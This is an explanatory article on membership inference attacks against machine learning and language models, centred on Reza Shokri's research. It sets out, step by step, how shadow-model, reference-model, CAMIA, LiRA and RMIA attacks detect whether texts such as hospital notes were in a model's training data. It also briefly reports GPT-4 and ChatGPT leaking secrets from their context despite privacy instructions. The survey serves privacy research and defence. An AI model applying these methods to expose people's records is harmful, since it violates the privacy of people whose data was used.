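# Reza Shokri on membership inference and memorization in language models

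## How a membership test works, and what was known before 2022

A membership inference attack is a test that uses a machine learning model's behaviour to guess whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker already has the record, but learning that it was used for training can itself reveal sensitive information. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, showing that a person's file was in the training data also shows that the person has the disease. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to genetics, where, before it was applied to neural networks, researchers had found ways to detect one person's genome in a mixture of many.

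Reza Shokri and three co-authors brought the test to machine learning in a paper they presented in 2017. Shokri is an associate professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore and has a doctorate from EPFL in Switzerland, according to the NUS School of Computing staff profile *Reza SHOKRI*. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) lists Google Research as Shokri's second affiliation.

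### Tokens and loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, goes through a text from left to right and at each step gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next yields the probability of the whole text:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

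For a text of any length this number is absurdly small, so researchers take the negative logarithm and divide by the number of tokens. The result is the loss:

loss = −(1/n) × [log Pr(x₁) + log Pr(x₂ | x₁) + … + log Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Low loss means the text was easy to predict. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% for each correct token, and a loss of 4.0 to about 2%.

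A membership test can work because training adjusts the model to lower its loss on the training texts. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best solution to that task, taken literally, would be to memorize which token follows every passage in the training set. Large models come nowhere near that on average. GPT-2's loss on its training data was only about 10% lower than on other text.

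A masked model, such as Google's BERT, instead learns to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. Training usually hides 15% of the tokens in a text, and the loss is an average over those tokens. The probabilities the model assigns to them do not multiply neatly into a probability for the whole text. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) had to work around this problem to test models trained on medical notes.

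### The membership game

Researchers describe the test as a game between a challenger and a tester. In the version in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), the challenger draws a training set from a population, trains a model on it, and flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or from the wider population. The tester gets the record and access to the model, and must say which of the two it came from. A tester who ignores the model will be right half the time.

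That baseline of one half depends on members (records from the training set) and non-members coming from the same population. Ye and colleagues give the extreme case in which all the members are red and all the non-members are blue. A tester could then win every round without querying the model, so a perfect score would not show that the model leaks anything.

What the test measures also depends on what stays fixed between rounds. If the challenger uses a new model and a new record each time, the result is an average over the whole training method. If the challenger keeps one record and retrains the model with and without it, the result measures how exposed that record is, which may be far more than average. Ye and colleagues describe both versions, among others, and argue that researchers had been comparing attack scores that measured different things.

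A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a membership test's errors are missed members or false alarms. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of members that the test correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Most tests give each record a score and flag those that pass a threshold. A looser threshold catches more members but also raises more false alarms. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve. The area under it, called the AUC, is the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

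For privacy, though, the far left of the curve, where false alarms are rare, matters most. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same accuracy, but the first completely exposes some people, while the second is useless.

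A low false positive rate also matters because members are often scarce. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 medical notes were in a model's training data. Even if a test catches all 1,000 members, a 10% false positive rate means it also flags 9,900 non-members. If the false positive rate is 0.1% and the test catches only a fifth of the members, it flags 200 members and 99 non-members, so about two-thirds of the flagged notes are members.

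### The 2017 attack

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, which appeared online in 2016 and at a conference in 2017, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues started from the observation that models often behave differently on data they were trained on. They attacked classifiers, not language models. A classifier takes a record, such as a customer's shopping history, and returns a probability for each of several classes, such as types of shopper. The attacker can send records to the classifier and see these probabilities but cannot see its internal workings.

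What does the difference in behaviour look like, though? The attacker cannot learn this from the target model (the model under test), because the attacker does not know which records are its members. The way out was to build imitations for which the attacker does know:

1. The attacker collects data that resembles the target's training data. If there is none to be had, the attacker can make some up, by starting from random records and altering them until the target model classifies them with confidence.
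2. On this data the attacker trains several "shadow models", using the same kind of model or the same commercial service as the target.
3. The attacker queries every shadow model with the records it was trained on and with an equal number that it was not, and labels the outputs "in" and "out".
4. These labelled outputs become the training data for another classifier, the attack model, which learns to tell "in" from "out". There is a separate one for each class.
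5. Finally, the attacker sends the record in question to the target and passes the answer to the attack model, which gives its verdict.

The main experiment used shopping histories sorted into 100 classes. The group used Google's and Amazon's machine learning services to train a model each on 10,000 of these histories, then ran the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, with 20 shadow models. The main results were 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon in its default setting, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures appear as accuracy in the paper's introduction, but the detailed results show that they are precision for the median class, meaning the share of flagged records that really were members. Recall was close to 100%. When the shadow models were trained on made-up data, overall precision against the Google model was still about 90%, but recall fell to 53%.

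The attack failed against a Google model that predicted income from census data, where its precision was 50.3%, about the same as random guessing. That model was almost as accurate on new records (84.2%) as on its training data (84.8%), whereas the Google shopping model scored 99.9% on its training data and only 66% on new records. Such a gap is a sign of overfitting, and across the experiments the attack was generally stronger when the gap was wider. However, one of the Amazon models was more overfitted than the Google shopping model and leaked less, so Shokri and colleagues concluded that the type and structure of the model also matter.

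### A cheaper test, and what it gets wrong

Shadow models are a lot of work, but Yeom and colleagues showed that an attacker could achieve much of the same success with a single query. The attacker computes the target model's loss on the record and calls the record a member if the loss is below a threshold, such as the model's average loss on its training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, this attack had a precision of 69%, compared with 72 to 74% for shadow models. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, its precision was 87%, compared with more than 99% for shadow models.

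They also proved that an overfitted classifier must leak membership. If a tester says "member" whenever the classifier gets a record right, the tester's true positive rate minus its false positive rate equals, on average, the gap between the classifier's accuracy on training data and on new data. But they also constructed models that generalize well and still leak membership, so leakage doesn't imply overfitting.

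Both tests look much worse when the scoring allows few false alarms. Carlini and colleagues re-ran them in 2021 on image classifiers that overfitted less. On CIFAR-10, both had an accuracy of a little under 60%, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the shadow-model attack found only 0.3% of the members and the loss threshold found practically none. In one such model, a high loss was good evidence that an image was not in the training data, but a low loss was almost no evidence that it was. The loss test was right about all of the 1% of images with the highest loss, but about only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable.

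Some records are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them. For example, a model might predict a stock letter closing that was not in its training data better than a rare medical note that was. The test therefore also uses a reference model, a second model ideally trained on similar data without the record, to estimate how predictable the record is anyway.

| Text | In the training data? | Loss under target | Loss under reference | Reference minus target |
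|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | No | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Rare note | Yes | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

A loss threshold of 2.0 gets both wrong. It flags the phrase as training data because any model would give it a low loss, and it misses the note because the target's loss on it is fairly high even after training. Any cut-off between 0 and 1.4 in the last column gets both right. Since loss is a logarithm, subtracting one loss from the other amounts to taking a likelihood ratio, the probability of the text under one model divided by its probability under another. A difference of 1.4 means that the target gives each token of the note about four times the probability that the reference does, and training on the note is a good explanation for that.

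A single reference model gives a difference in loss but no obvious threshold. Ye and colleagues train many reference models without the record and measure each one's loss on it. If the tester accepts a 1% false positive rate, the threshold for that record is the loss that only 1% of the reference models fall below. Each record gets its own threshold, and the tester knows roughly what the error rate will be in advance. This assumes that the reference models' training data resembles the target's. If the target was trained on hospital notes and the reference models on novels, the target will have a lower loss on any hospital note, member or not, and the difference will be misleading. For a large language model, training even one reference model is also expensive, let alone dozens.

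### Membership, memorization and extraction

Membership means that a record was in a given dataset. Memorization is a model's retention of particular training text, as opposed to general patterns, and researchers measure it in different ways. One definition is based on how differently the model would treat a record if that record alone had been missing from training. Checking this requires retraining, which is far too expensive for large models, so the most popular definition, as Tao and Shokri note, is based on whether the model's output matches a training text word for word. Extraction means getting the model to output such text.

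The three do not always occur together. A model may train on a record and retain nothing of it, in which case a membership test will fail even though the record was in the training data. A model can also reproduce text without revealing much about any one document. GPT-2, for example, could recite the whole MIT software licence, which occurs thousands of times on the web. In their 2020 work on extraction, Carlini and colleagues therefore count how many training documents contain a string, and treat its memorization as more worrying the fewer there are.

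In "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a membership test to find memorized text in GPT-2's output. They generated 200,000 passages with each of three methods, ranked them by how likely they were to come from the training data, and inspected the top candidates. Of the 1,800 passages they checked, 604 contained memorized training text, which OpenAI helped confirm against the original data. The memorized text included a private individual's name, address and phone number.

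The ranking method greatly affected how many memorized texts the group found. For passages that GPT-2 generated without a prompt, ranking by the model's own loss found 9 memorized texts in 100 candidates. Many of the others were endless repetitions or predictable sequences such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Ranking by comparison with a smaller GPT-2 found 41. The smaller model was a far from ideal reference because it had been trained on the same data, and the group was relying on it to have memorized less. Comparison with an ordinary file-compression program, which needs no training, found 59.

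## 2022: testing language models trained on medical notes

Training a language model on hospital notes is expensive, and researchers who have done it often want to share the model even though privacy law bars them from sharing the notes. Two studies in 2021 gave some evidence that sharing a masked language model was fairly safe.

For *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues trained versions of BERT on MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care notes. MIMIC-III has placeholders where patients' names would be, so they filled in invented names, then tried to recover who had which illness. In one test they gave the model a sentence that named a patient and left the condition blank, and ranked the possible conditions by how well they fitted. The ranking had an AUC of 0.614, compared with 0.926 for a ranking that ignored the name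 and used only how common each condition was. Even a model whose training data had the patient's name in front of every sentence did hardly any better (0.616). However, Lehman and colleagues warned that they had tried only fairly simple attacks, and advised researchers to release only models trained on de-identified notes.

Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, ran membership tests on clinical versions of BERT and GPT-2. They measured leakage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The highest leakage was about 7%, for GPT-2 when the attacker had access to the model's internal workings. BERT leaked less, and they suggested this was partly due to random masking, because the attacker hides different words from the ones hidden in training, which makes the test less accurate.

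Mireshghallah and colleagues, including Shokri, suspected that the earlier tests were flawed. Those attacks had judged each text without comparing the target model to a reference model. A likelihood ratio was the obvious remedy, but it requires the probability of a whole text, which a masked model doesn't provide.

### Getting a likelihood ratio from a masked model

BERT predicts each word from the words on both sides, so multiplying its word probabilities doesn't give the probability of a text. In "patient denies pain", it uses "pain" to predict "denies" and "denies" to predict "pain". Multiplying those two probabilities would count the same connection twice, and the products for all possible texts wouldn't add up to 1.

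The group instead gave each text an "energy", which is low when the model predicts the text well. To compute it, they hid a random 15% of the tokens, added up the negative log probabilities of the true tokens, repeated this with other random maskings and took the average:

E(s) = −(1/K) × Σ (over K maskings) Σ (over hidden tokens) log p(token | visible text)

With six tokens hidden at a time, a 40-token text can be masked in about 3.8 million ways. The group used only ten random maskings.

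An energy can be turned into a probability:

p(s) = e^(−E(s)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of e^(−E) over every possible text, which nobody can compute. Fortunately, the test only needs to compare two models:

log [p_target(s) / p_reference(s)] = E_reference(s) − E_target(s) + (log Z_reference − log Z_target)

The term in brackets is unknown, but it depends only on the two models, so it is the same for every text. Dropping it shifts all the scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The score is then the reference model's energy minus the target's, and a text counts as a member if the difference is large enough.

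### The results on ClinicalBERT

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested ClinicalBERT models that Lehman and colleagues had already trained on MIMIC-III, so they did not have to train any models themselves. The tests took 18 hours on one graphics card. They describe the training data as 1,247,291 notes from 46,520 patients, although Lehman and colleagues seem to attribute that many notes to the 27,906 patients whose names appear in them.

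The reference model was PubMed-BERT, which was trained on about four billion words of biomedical text but not on MIMIC-III. The members were 4,072 passages from 99 patients in the training data, and the group drew a new sample of them ten times and averaged the results. The non-members were 4,072 passages from 89 MIMIC-III patients whose notes were not in the training data. Journal articles are a poor match for hospital shorthand, which gives ClinicalBERT an advantage over PubMed-BERT, but that advantage applies to both members and non-members when both come from MIMIC-III.

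The first row of the table gives the main result, and each later row changes one thing. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Test | AUC, loss alone | AUC, with reference | Recall, loss alone | Recall, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, passages of 20 to 60 tokens | 0.662 | 0.900 | 15.6% | 79.2% |
| Passages of 10 to 20 tokens | 0.516 | 0.830 | 7.2% | 68.2% |
| Largest model, trained for longer | 0.700 | 0.905 | 22.2% | 79.3% |
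| Ordinary BERT as reference | 0.662 | 0.883 | 15.6% | 71.5% |
| Non-members from another dataset, i2b2 | 0.812 | 0.881 | 39.0% | 69.9% |
| Model trained with names in front of every passage | 0.561 | 0.960 | 7.8% | 91.3% |

The gap is even wider at a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test using the loss alone found 1.1% of the members, while the comparison with PubMed-BERT found 60.4%. The earlier impression that masked models leak little was therefore largely due to the choice of test.

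On short passages, using the loss alone was barely better than guessing. As the reference model, ordinary BERT, trained on general text such as Wikipedia, did almost as well as PubMed-BERT. Model size hardly mattered. The largest model had a slightly higher AUC, which the group took as a hint that bigger models memorize more, but at a 1% false positive rate its recall was lower than the base model's (56.2% against 60.4%).

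The group also combined all of a patient's passages to make a single judgment about each patient. This raised the AUC to 0.992, though the loss alone reached 0.915. This result is more worrying for patients because a hospital stay produces many notes and an attacker may have several, but it is based on fewer than 200 patients.

The best single predictor of whether a passage was exposed was the number of symbols it contained, such as asterisks and dashes. A simple classifier that also used a passage's length and its rarest words found 61% of the exposed passages. Of the passages it flagged, 72% were exposed, compared with 44% of all passages. These features are useful indicators of what the models retain, but they leave much of it unexplained.

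### How often a flagged note is really a member

The reported precision of the main test, 88.9%, depends on the even split between members and non-members. With 1,000 of each, a recall of 79.2% gives 792 correct flags and a false positive rate of 10% gives 100 wrong ones, so about 89% of the flags are right. If only one record in a hundred is a member, the same error rates give 79 correct flags and 990 wrong ones per 10,000 records, so only about 7% are right. In general, if a share m of the records are members,

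precision = (m × recall) / (m × recall + (1 − m) × false positive rate)

| Share of members | Precision at 10% false positives | Precision at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 38% |

How much this matters depends on who is running the test. Someone testing a large number of notes would mostly get false alarms. An attacker who already has good reason to think a particular patient was in the data starts with much better odds. A hospital that wants to know whether its model leaks needs only the two error rates.

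*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) criticizes earlier work on clinical models for mostly assuming that the attacker already has part of a patient's notes. Its own attacks vary with what an attacker could plausibly know.

### What separates members from non-members?

The i2b2 row of the table is much weaker evidence than the main test, in which members and non-members both come from MIMIC-III. The i2b2 non-members come from a separate collection of medical notes, so a tester could score well by recognizing the style of MIMIC-III. The attack that uses only the loss seems to have benefited from this, since its AUC rose from 0.662 in the main test to 0.812, and reached a perfect 1.000 at the patient level. Later benchmarks whose members and non-members differed in date had a similar problem.

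The highest AUC in the table, 0.960, has a related problem. That model was trained on passages with the patient's name in front, and Mireshghallah and colleagues tested it on members in the same form, but they report that the non-members had no names attached. They attribute the improvement to the names making members harder to predict, which hurts a loss threshold but not a comparison with a reference model. They may well be right, but a model trained with a name in front of every passage will also have learned to predict one there, whoever it belongs to, while PubMed-BERT will not. Part of the score may therefore reflect the presence of a name rather than memorization of the passage. Putting unseen patients' names in front of the non-members would have separated the two explanations.

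Vakili and Dalianis (2023), two researchers at Stockholm University, looked at names more directly in *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails*. They reran the test with the original group's data and code, using training passages that mention patients by name, but swapped every name for a different one. The AUC only fell from 0.882 to 0.865, so the test evidently depends mostly on the rest of the note. A hospital that replaced every name before training would have helped its patients, but its score would have barely improved. The result also fits Lehman and colleagues' finding that a model can retain the wording of a note without firmly linking it to a name. Vakili and Dalianis say it "remains to be shown" which features of a note give it away.

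Their rerun also shows how hard it is for an outsider to set the threshold. They used i2b2 notes to set it for a false positive rate of 10%. On MIMIC-III, that threshold gave a precision of 99% and a recall of 55%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this implies a false positive rate of about 0.6%. The threshold was therefore stricter than intended, but with a different pair of datasets it might be too lenient.

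Mireshghallah and colleagues write that membership tests aren't enough for a thorough privacy analysis, which would also need attacks that reconstruct records and attacks that infer properties of the training data. They suggest differential privacy as a defence against their own test.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. The usual method caps each example's influence on every training update and adds random noise. Formally, take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. For any set S of possible models,

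Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S]

The smaller ε is, the stronger the protection. Let S be all the models for which a tester would call the extra record a member. The inequality then means that the true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate. With ε = 2, a test with 1% false positives can catch no more than 7.4% of members, however good the test is. (Practical versions add a tiny allowance for failure.)

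The noise also makes the model worse. When Jagannatha and colleagues trained BERT on MIMIC-III with an ε below 1, its loss on new notes was at least 5.65, compared with 3.49 for a BERT that had not been trained on clinical notes. With much less noise the loss fell to 2.00, but ε was then too large to give a meaningful guarantee. They still considered such models reasonably private because their attacks found leakage of less than about 1%. Those attacks used no reference model, though, and the 2022 results show that such attacks can miss much of the leakage.

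### Why protecting records may not protect privacy

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), including Mireshghallah and Shokri, argue that a model might not preserve privacy even if it came with a strong guarantee for every record. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flowing as the norms of its context allow. For example, a patient's history may be shared with a doctor but not with an advertiser. People protect the secrets they remember by judging whom to tell, but Brown, Lee and colleagues thought language models lacked the understanding of context to do that.

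Brown and colleagues' main example is a woman, Alice, who texts her friend Bob about her divorce. Bob asks who will get custody of the children, and later tells Charlie the news. Deleting Alice's messages leaves the secret in Bob's. A filter might catch the word "divorce" but miss the custody question, which is just as revealing to a reader who knows what custody disputes usually imply. A filter also misses a social security number if someone spells out the digits in words. They accept that deleting identifiers helps with information in a fixed format, but not that it can support a general claim of privacy.

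Their objection to differential privacy is about what counts as a record. If a record is one sentence, the guarantee covers that sentence, but the same secret may be in a dozen others. If it is everything one user wrote, Bob's messages about Alice's divorce are a separate record from hers. Extending the guarantee to a group of k people raises ε to kε. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for a year before publication, and sharing the story among themselves did not make it less secret. Even with an ε of 0.1 for each journalist, the group's ε would be 30. Since e^30 is about ten trillion, the guarantee would provide no protection.

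The problem persists in a more recent model. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a Google model with a billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start at an ε of at most 2. They prompted it with the openings of about a million training samples and detected no memorization. It performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. But its guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence, so the protection for a secret that appears in many places is much weaker than an ε of 2 suggests.

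Brown and colleagues conclude that language models should be trained only on text that people explicitly intended for public use. Being accessible online isn't enough, because the web contains leaked emails, private details posted out of malice, and posts that their authors later deleted. They also don't think asking users for consent would solve the problem, because even experts only partly understand the risks, and a user cannot consent for everyone who appears in their messages or control what other people write about them. A company could still adapt a public model to one person's private data if the adapted model stays with that person and nobody else uses it.

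This demanding standard would rule out the public release of a model trained on real hospital notes, with or without names. The authors admit that suitable text is hard to identify, and they stress how much the best models depend on enormous datasets. They argue more convincingly that a record-level guarantee doesn't justify calling a model "privacy-preserving" than that developers could do without other text. They also grant that training a model with differential privacy is better for the individual than training the same model without it.

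Models can also leak information from the text they are given to work with, not just from their training data. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, again with Shokri, had models write meeting summaries and to-do lists from conversations that included a secret. Despite instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 revealed the secret to the wrong people 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%. None of the seven newer models in *Loose Lips* (2026) combined a high rate of task completion with a low rate of leakage.

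## 2023 to 2025: do the tests work on large pretrained models?

In 2022, Mireshghallah and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.90 on medical models that had been trained on the same notes many times. Pretraining, the main stage of training a large language model, usually makes only about one pass over billions or trillions of tokens. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) tried membership tests under those conditions and found that in most cases they barely beat guessing.

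### Close to guessing

The group tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub. They drew members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. They released the data and code as a benchmark called MIMIR.

They tried five attacks. One used the loss alone, and another subtracted a reference model's loss. Two more compared the loss with the text's compressed size or with the loss on slightly altered copies. The fifth, Min-K%, used only the least likely tokens. Except on GitHub data, no attack on any model had an AUC above 0.6. The table gives AUCs for the largest model (12 billion parameters).

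| Source | Loss alone | With reference model | Loss alone, non-members filtered for low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.666 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.574 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.780 |
| ArXiv | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.787 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.878 |

The reference model helped these tests much less than PubMed-BERT had helped the medical ones. Every developer collects as much of the web as possible, so their training data overlaps and a suitable reference model is hard to find. Duan and colleagues tried several and used the best, StableLM.

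They attributed the weak results partly to the amount of training data. They tested snapshots of Pythia saved during training, attacking texts each snapshot had just been trained on. The AUC generally rose quickly in the first few thousand steps, then declined as the model was trained on more data. In models that had made several passes over a smaller set of web pages, the AUC rose steadily with the number of passes.

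Another cause is that many non-members partly overlap with the training data. In the average Wikipedia non-member, 32.5% of runs of seven consecutive words also occur in the training data, compared with 39.3% for ArXiv and 76.9% for GitHub. When the group kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, the attacks did much better (last column of the table).

But they advise against building benchmarks this way. The filter selects the non-members least like the training data, so a test can score well just by recognizing unusual text.

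The overlap also raises the question of what should count as a member. The group changed a few tokens in texts from the training data, and the attacks classified the altered texts as non-members with high confidence, often higher than for real non-members. That is correct by the strict definition, but it does little to address the privacy concerns of someone whose letter was in the training data with one word changed.

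### Following the loss from token to token

Shokri and four co-authors replied with an attack called CAMIA. Their paper, *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), argues that earlier attacks failed largely because they reduced a text to one overall loss. How much a low loss on a word reveals depends on the words before it. *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, a post by Brave, the browser company where several of the authors worked, uses Harry Potter as an example. If a passage has already mentioned "Harry Potter", any good model will predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". If the passage starts with "Harry", predicting "Potter" depends more on what the model memorized in training.

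CAMIA therefore takes the loss on every token and computes several signals from the sequence:

- The average loss over the early tokens, such as the first 200, where the model has little context to help it.
- The slope of the loss. On a text from the training data, the loss tends to fall faster as the model reads on.
- How irregularly the loss fluctuates, which tends to be more on unseen text.
- The share of tokens with a low loss. This is less sensitive to outliers than an average. In one text that switched from English to Bulgarian, a single token had a loss of 484.
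- The loss divided by the share of distinct tokens, which corrects for repetitive text. On GitHub, this correction alone raised the true positive rate of one small model from 23% to 63%, at a false positive rate of 1%.
- The drop in loss when the model reads the same text again. Unseen text benefits more from the repetition.

To combine the signals, the attacker needs a sample of texts known to be non-members. For each signal, the attacker calculates the share of these non-members that look at least as much like members as the text in question does. If only 3% have a slope at least as steep as the text's, its value for that signal is 0.03. The simplest rule adds up the values for all the signals and flags texts with a low total as members. This version needs no known members, but the attacker must have access to the model's token losses. Another version also uses known members to learn a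 weight for each signal.

CAMIA's headline result is for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on ArXiv papers. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 32.00% of the members, compared with 20.11% for Min-K%, the best earlier attack. The gain varied a lot by source. The share of members found rose from 2.63% to 5.56% on the forum Hacker News, but only from 19.45% to 19.94% on PubMed Central.

The 32% also depends on the rule for combining the signals. Simply adding them found 23.91%. In a separate comparison of four rules on ArXiv, the best found 32.11% and the worst 19.63%, slightly less than Min-K%. On GitHub, the rule that did worst on ArXiv did best, with 67.13%, and the one that did best on ArXiv did worst, with 33.03%. An attacker with no known members would have trouble choosing a rule.

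The choice of non-members matters even more. The headline result uses a version of MIMIR with the strict overlap filter. In the 2024 version of the paper, Chang and colleagues explain that this filter admits a non-member only if less than 20% of its seven-word runs appear in the training data. They consider the membership of texts with more overlap ambiguous. The next table gives the true positive rate on ArXiv under different filters, at a false positive rate of 1%. Guessing would score 1%. The CAMIA results in the table use simple addition.

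| Overlap allowed for non-members | Loss alone | Min-K% | CAMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% of 7-word runs | 14.94% | 20.11% | 23.91% |
| Under 20% of 13-word runs | 2.74% | 1.76% | 4.00% |
| Under 80% of 13-word runs | 0.50% | 0.43% | 0.41% |

With the loosest filter, no attack did better than chance. With the strictest, a simple word-counting classifier that never queried the model had an AUC of 0.76, not far below CAMIA's 0.81. That classifier found no members at a false positive rate of 1%, so differences in vocabulary don't easily explain the main result. But a text chosen because it doesn't resemble the training data would probably have a higher loss even if the model retained nothing about individual texts.

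The middle row is a fairer test because the word-counting classifier's AUC was only 0.53 there. CAMIA still did better than the other attacks, so the improvement seems real, though it started from a very low base.

### Thousands of models for a stronger test

The attacks described so far used either no reference model or an imperfect, borrowed one. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether this explained the attacks' poor performance. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to about 20 billion tokens of web text.

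Most of their experiments use LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced in 2021. It works as follows:

1. Train many reference models on random halves of a large pool of texts, so that about half of the models have seen any given text.
2. Compute every reference model's loss on the text in question.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw the text and another to the losses of those that did not.
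4. Compute the target's loss on the text, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

Suppose the average loss on a text is 2.90 for models that saw it in training and 3.00 for those that did not, and the target model's loss is 2.88. If the standard deviation in each group is 0.05, the likelihood ratio is about 16, which is fairly strong evidence of membership. If it is 0.10, the ratio is only about 2. So even when training on a text reliably lowers its loss, membership can be hard to detect if random differences between training runs are large enough.

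This design also avoids the problem with filters, because members and non-members are random samples from the same pool. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each attack. They trained each target model for one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
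|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

All of these are better than guessing, but none reaches 0.7. They don't rise or fall steadily with model size when the training data grows along with the model. But when the group trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones leaked more.

Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would not have helped much. Hayes and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in this setting. Their largest model is far smaller than a leading commercial model, so the limit may not apply to models of that size.

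AUC is also a poor measure of how reliable a verdict on a single text is. The later conference version of the study, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), reports that many verdicts depend so much on the randomness of training that they are statistically no different from a coin flip. This is a more serious problem than a modest AUC for anyone who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular document.

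Detecting a text was also much easier than extracting it. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. The group took the first 50 tokens of each text as a prompt and calculated how likely the model was to produce the next 50. For the most extractable member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success, or about a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt. Training on these members had affected the model's loss on them without making it likely to reproduce them.

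### RMIA, and a dispute over its implementation

LiRA takes a lot of compute because it relies on many reference models. In 2024, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri introduced the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which is designed to work with only a few. To compensate, it also compares the text with other texts from the same population.

For a text x, RMIA divides its probability under the target by p(x), its average probability under the reference models. It does the same for each comparison text z. The score is the share of comparison texts for which

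[p(x | target) / p(x)] ÷ [p(z | target) / p(z)] ≥ γ

where γ is a threshold of at least 1. A text with a score of 0.95 beats 95% of the comparison texts by the required margin.

Hayes and colleagues compared RMIA with LiRA on their 140-million-parameter model. With 4 reference models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64, LiRA had the higher AUC, 0.678 to RMIA's 0.658, so they chose LiRA.

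Tao and Shokri object that this version of RMIA differs from the one in the original paper, which could have affected its performance. They don't specify the difference, but it may be the ratio, which they define with probabilities, whereas Hayes and colleagues allow other measures, such as the loss. Even so, Tao and Shokri say, the gap between the two attacks with many reference models is within the normal variation between runs. Both sides agree that RMIA can be the better choice when reference models are scarce. Neither attack reached an AUC of 0.7 in this comparison.

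Both groups also point out that RMIA's score is coarse. It is a proportion, so with 100 comparison texts it can take only 101 values, and many texts will tie for the top score. That makes it hard to set a threshold with very few false alarms. Tao and Shokri's version, InfoRMIA, averages the logarithm of the ratio over the comparison texts instead of counting how many pass a threshold. They tested both methods on GPT-2 models trained on news articles, with 100 comparison texts. The AUC rose only from 0.857 to 0.878, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, RMIA found no members and InfoRMIA found 12% of them.

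### Scoring single tokens

Tao and Shokri then apply the same idea to each token, treating every prediction as a small membership test of its own. The other tokens in the model's vocabulary take the place of the comparison texts, so there is no need to collect any. The score of the true token x is

score(x) = log [p(x | target) / p(x)] + Σ p(z) × log [p(z) / p(z | target)]

Here p is the average prediction of the reference models, and the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. The first term measures how much more probability the target assigns to the true token than the references do. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the target's predictions as a whole differ from the references'.

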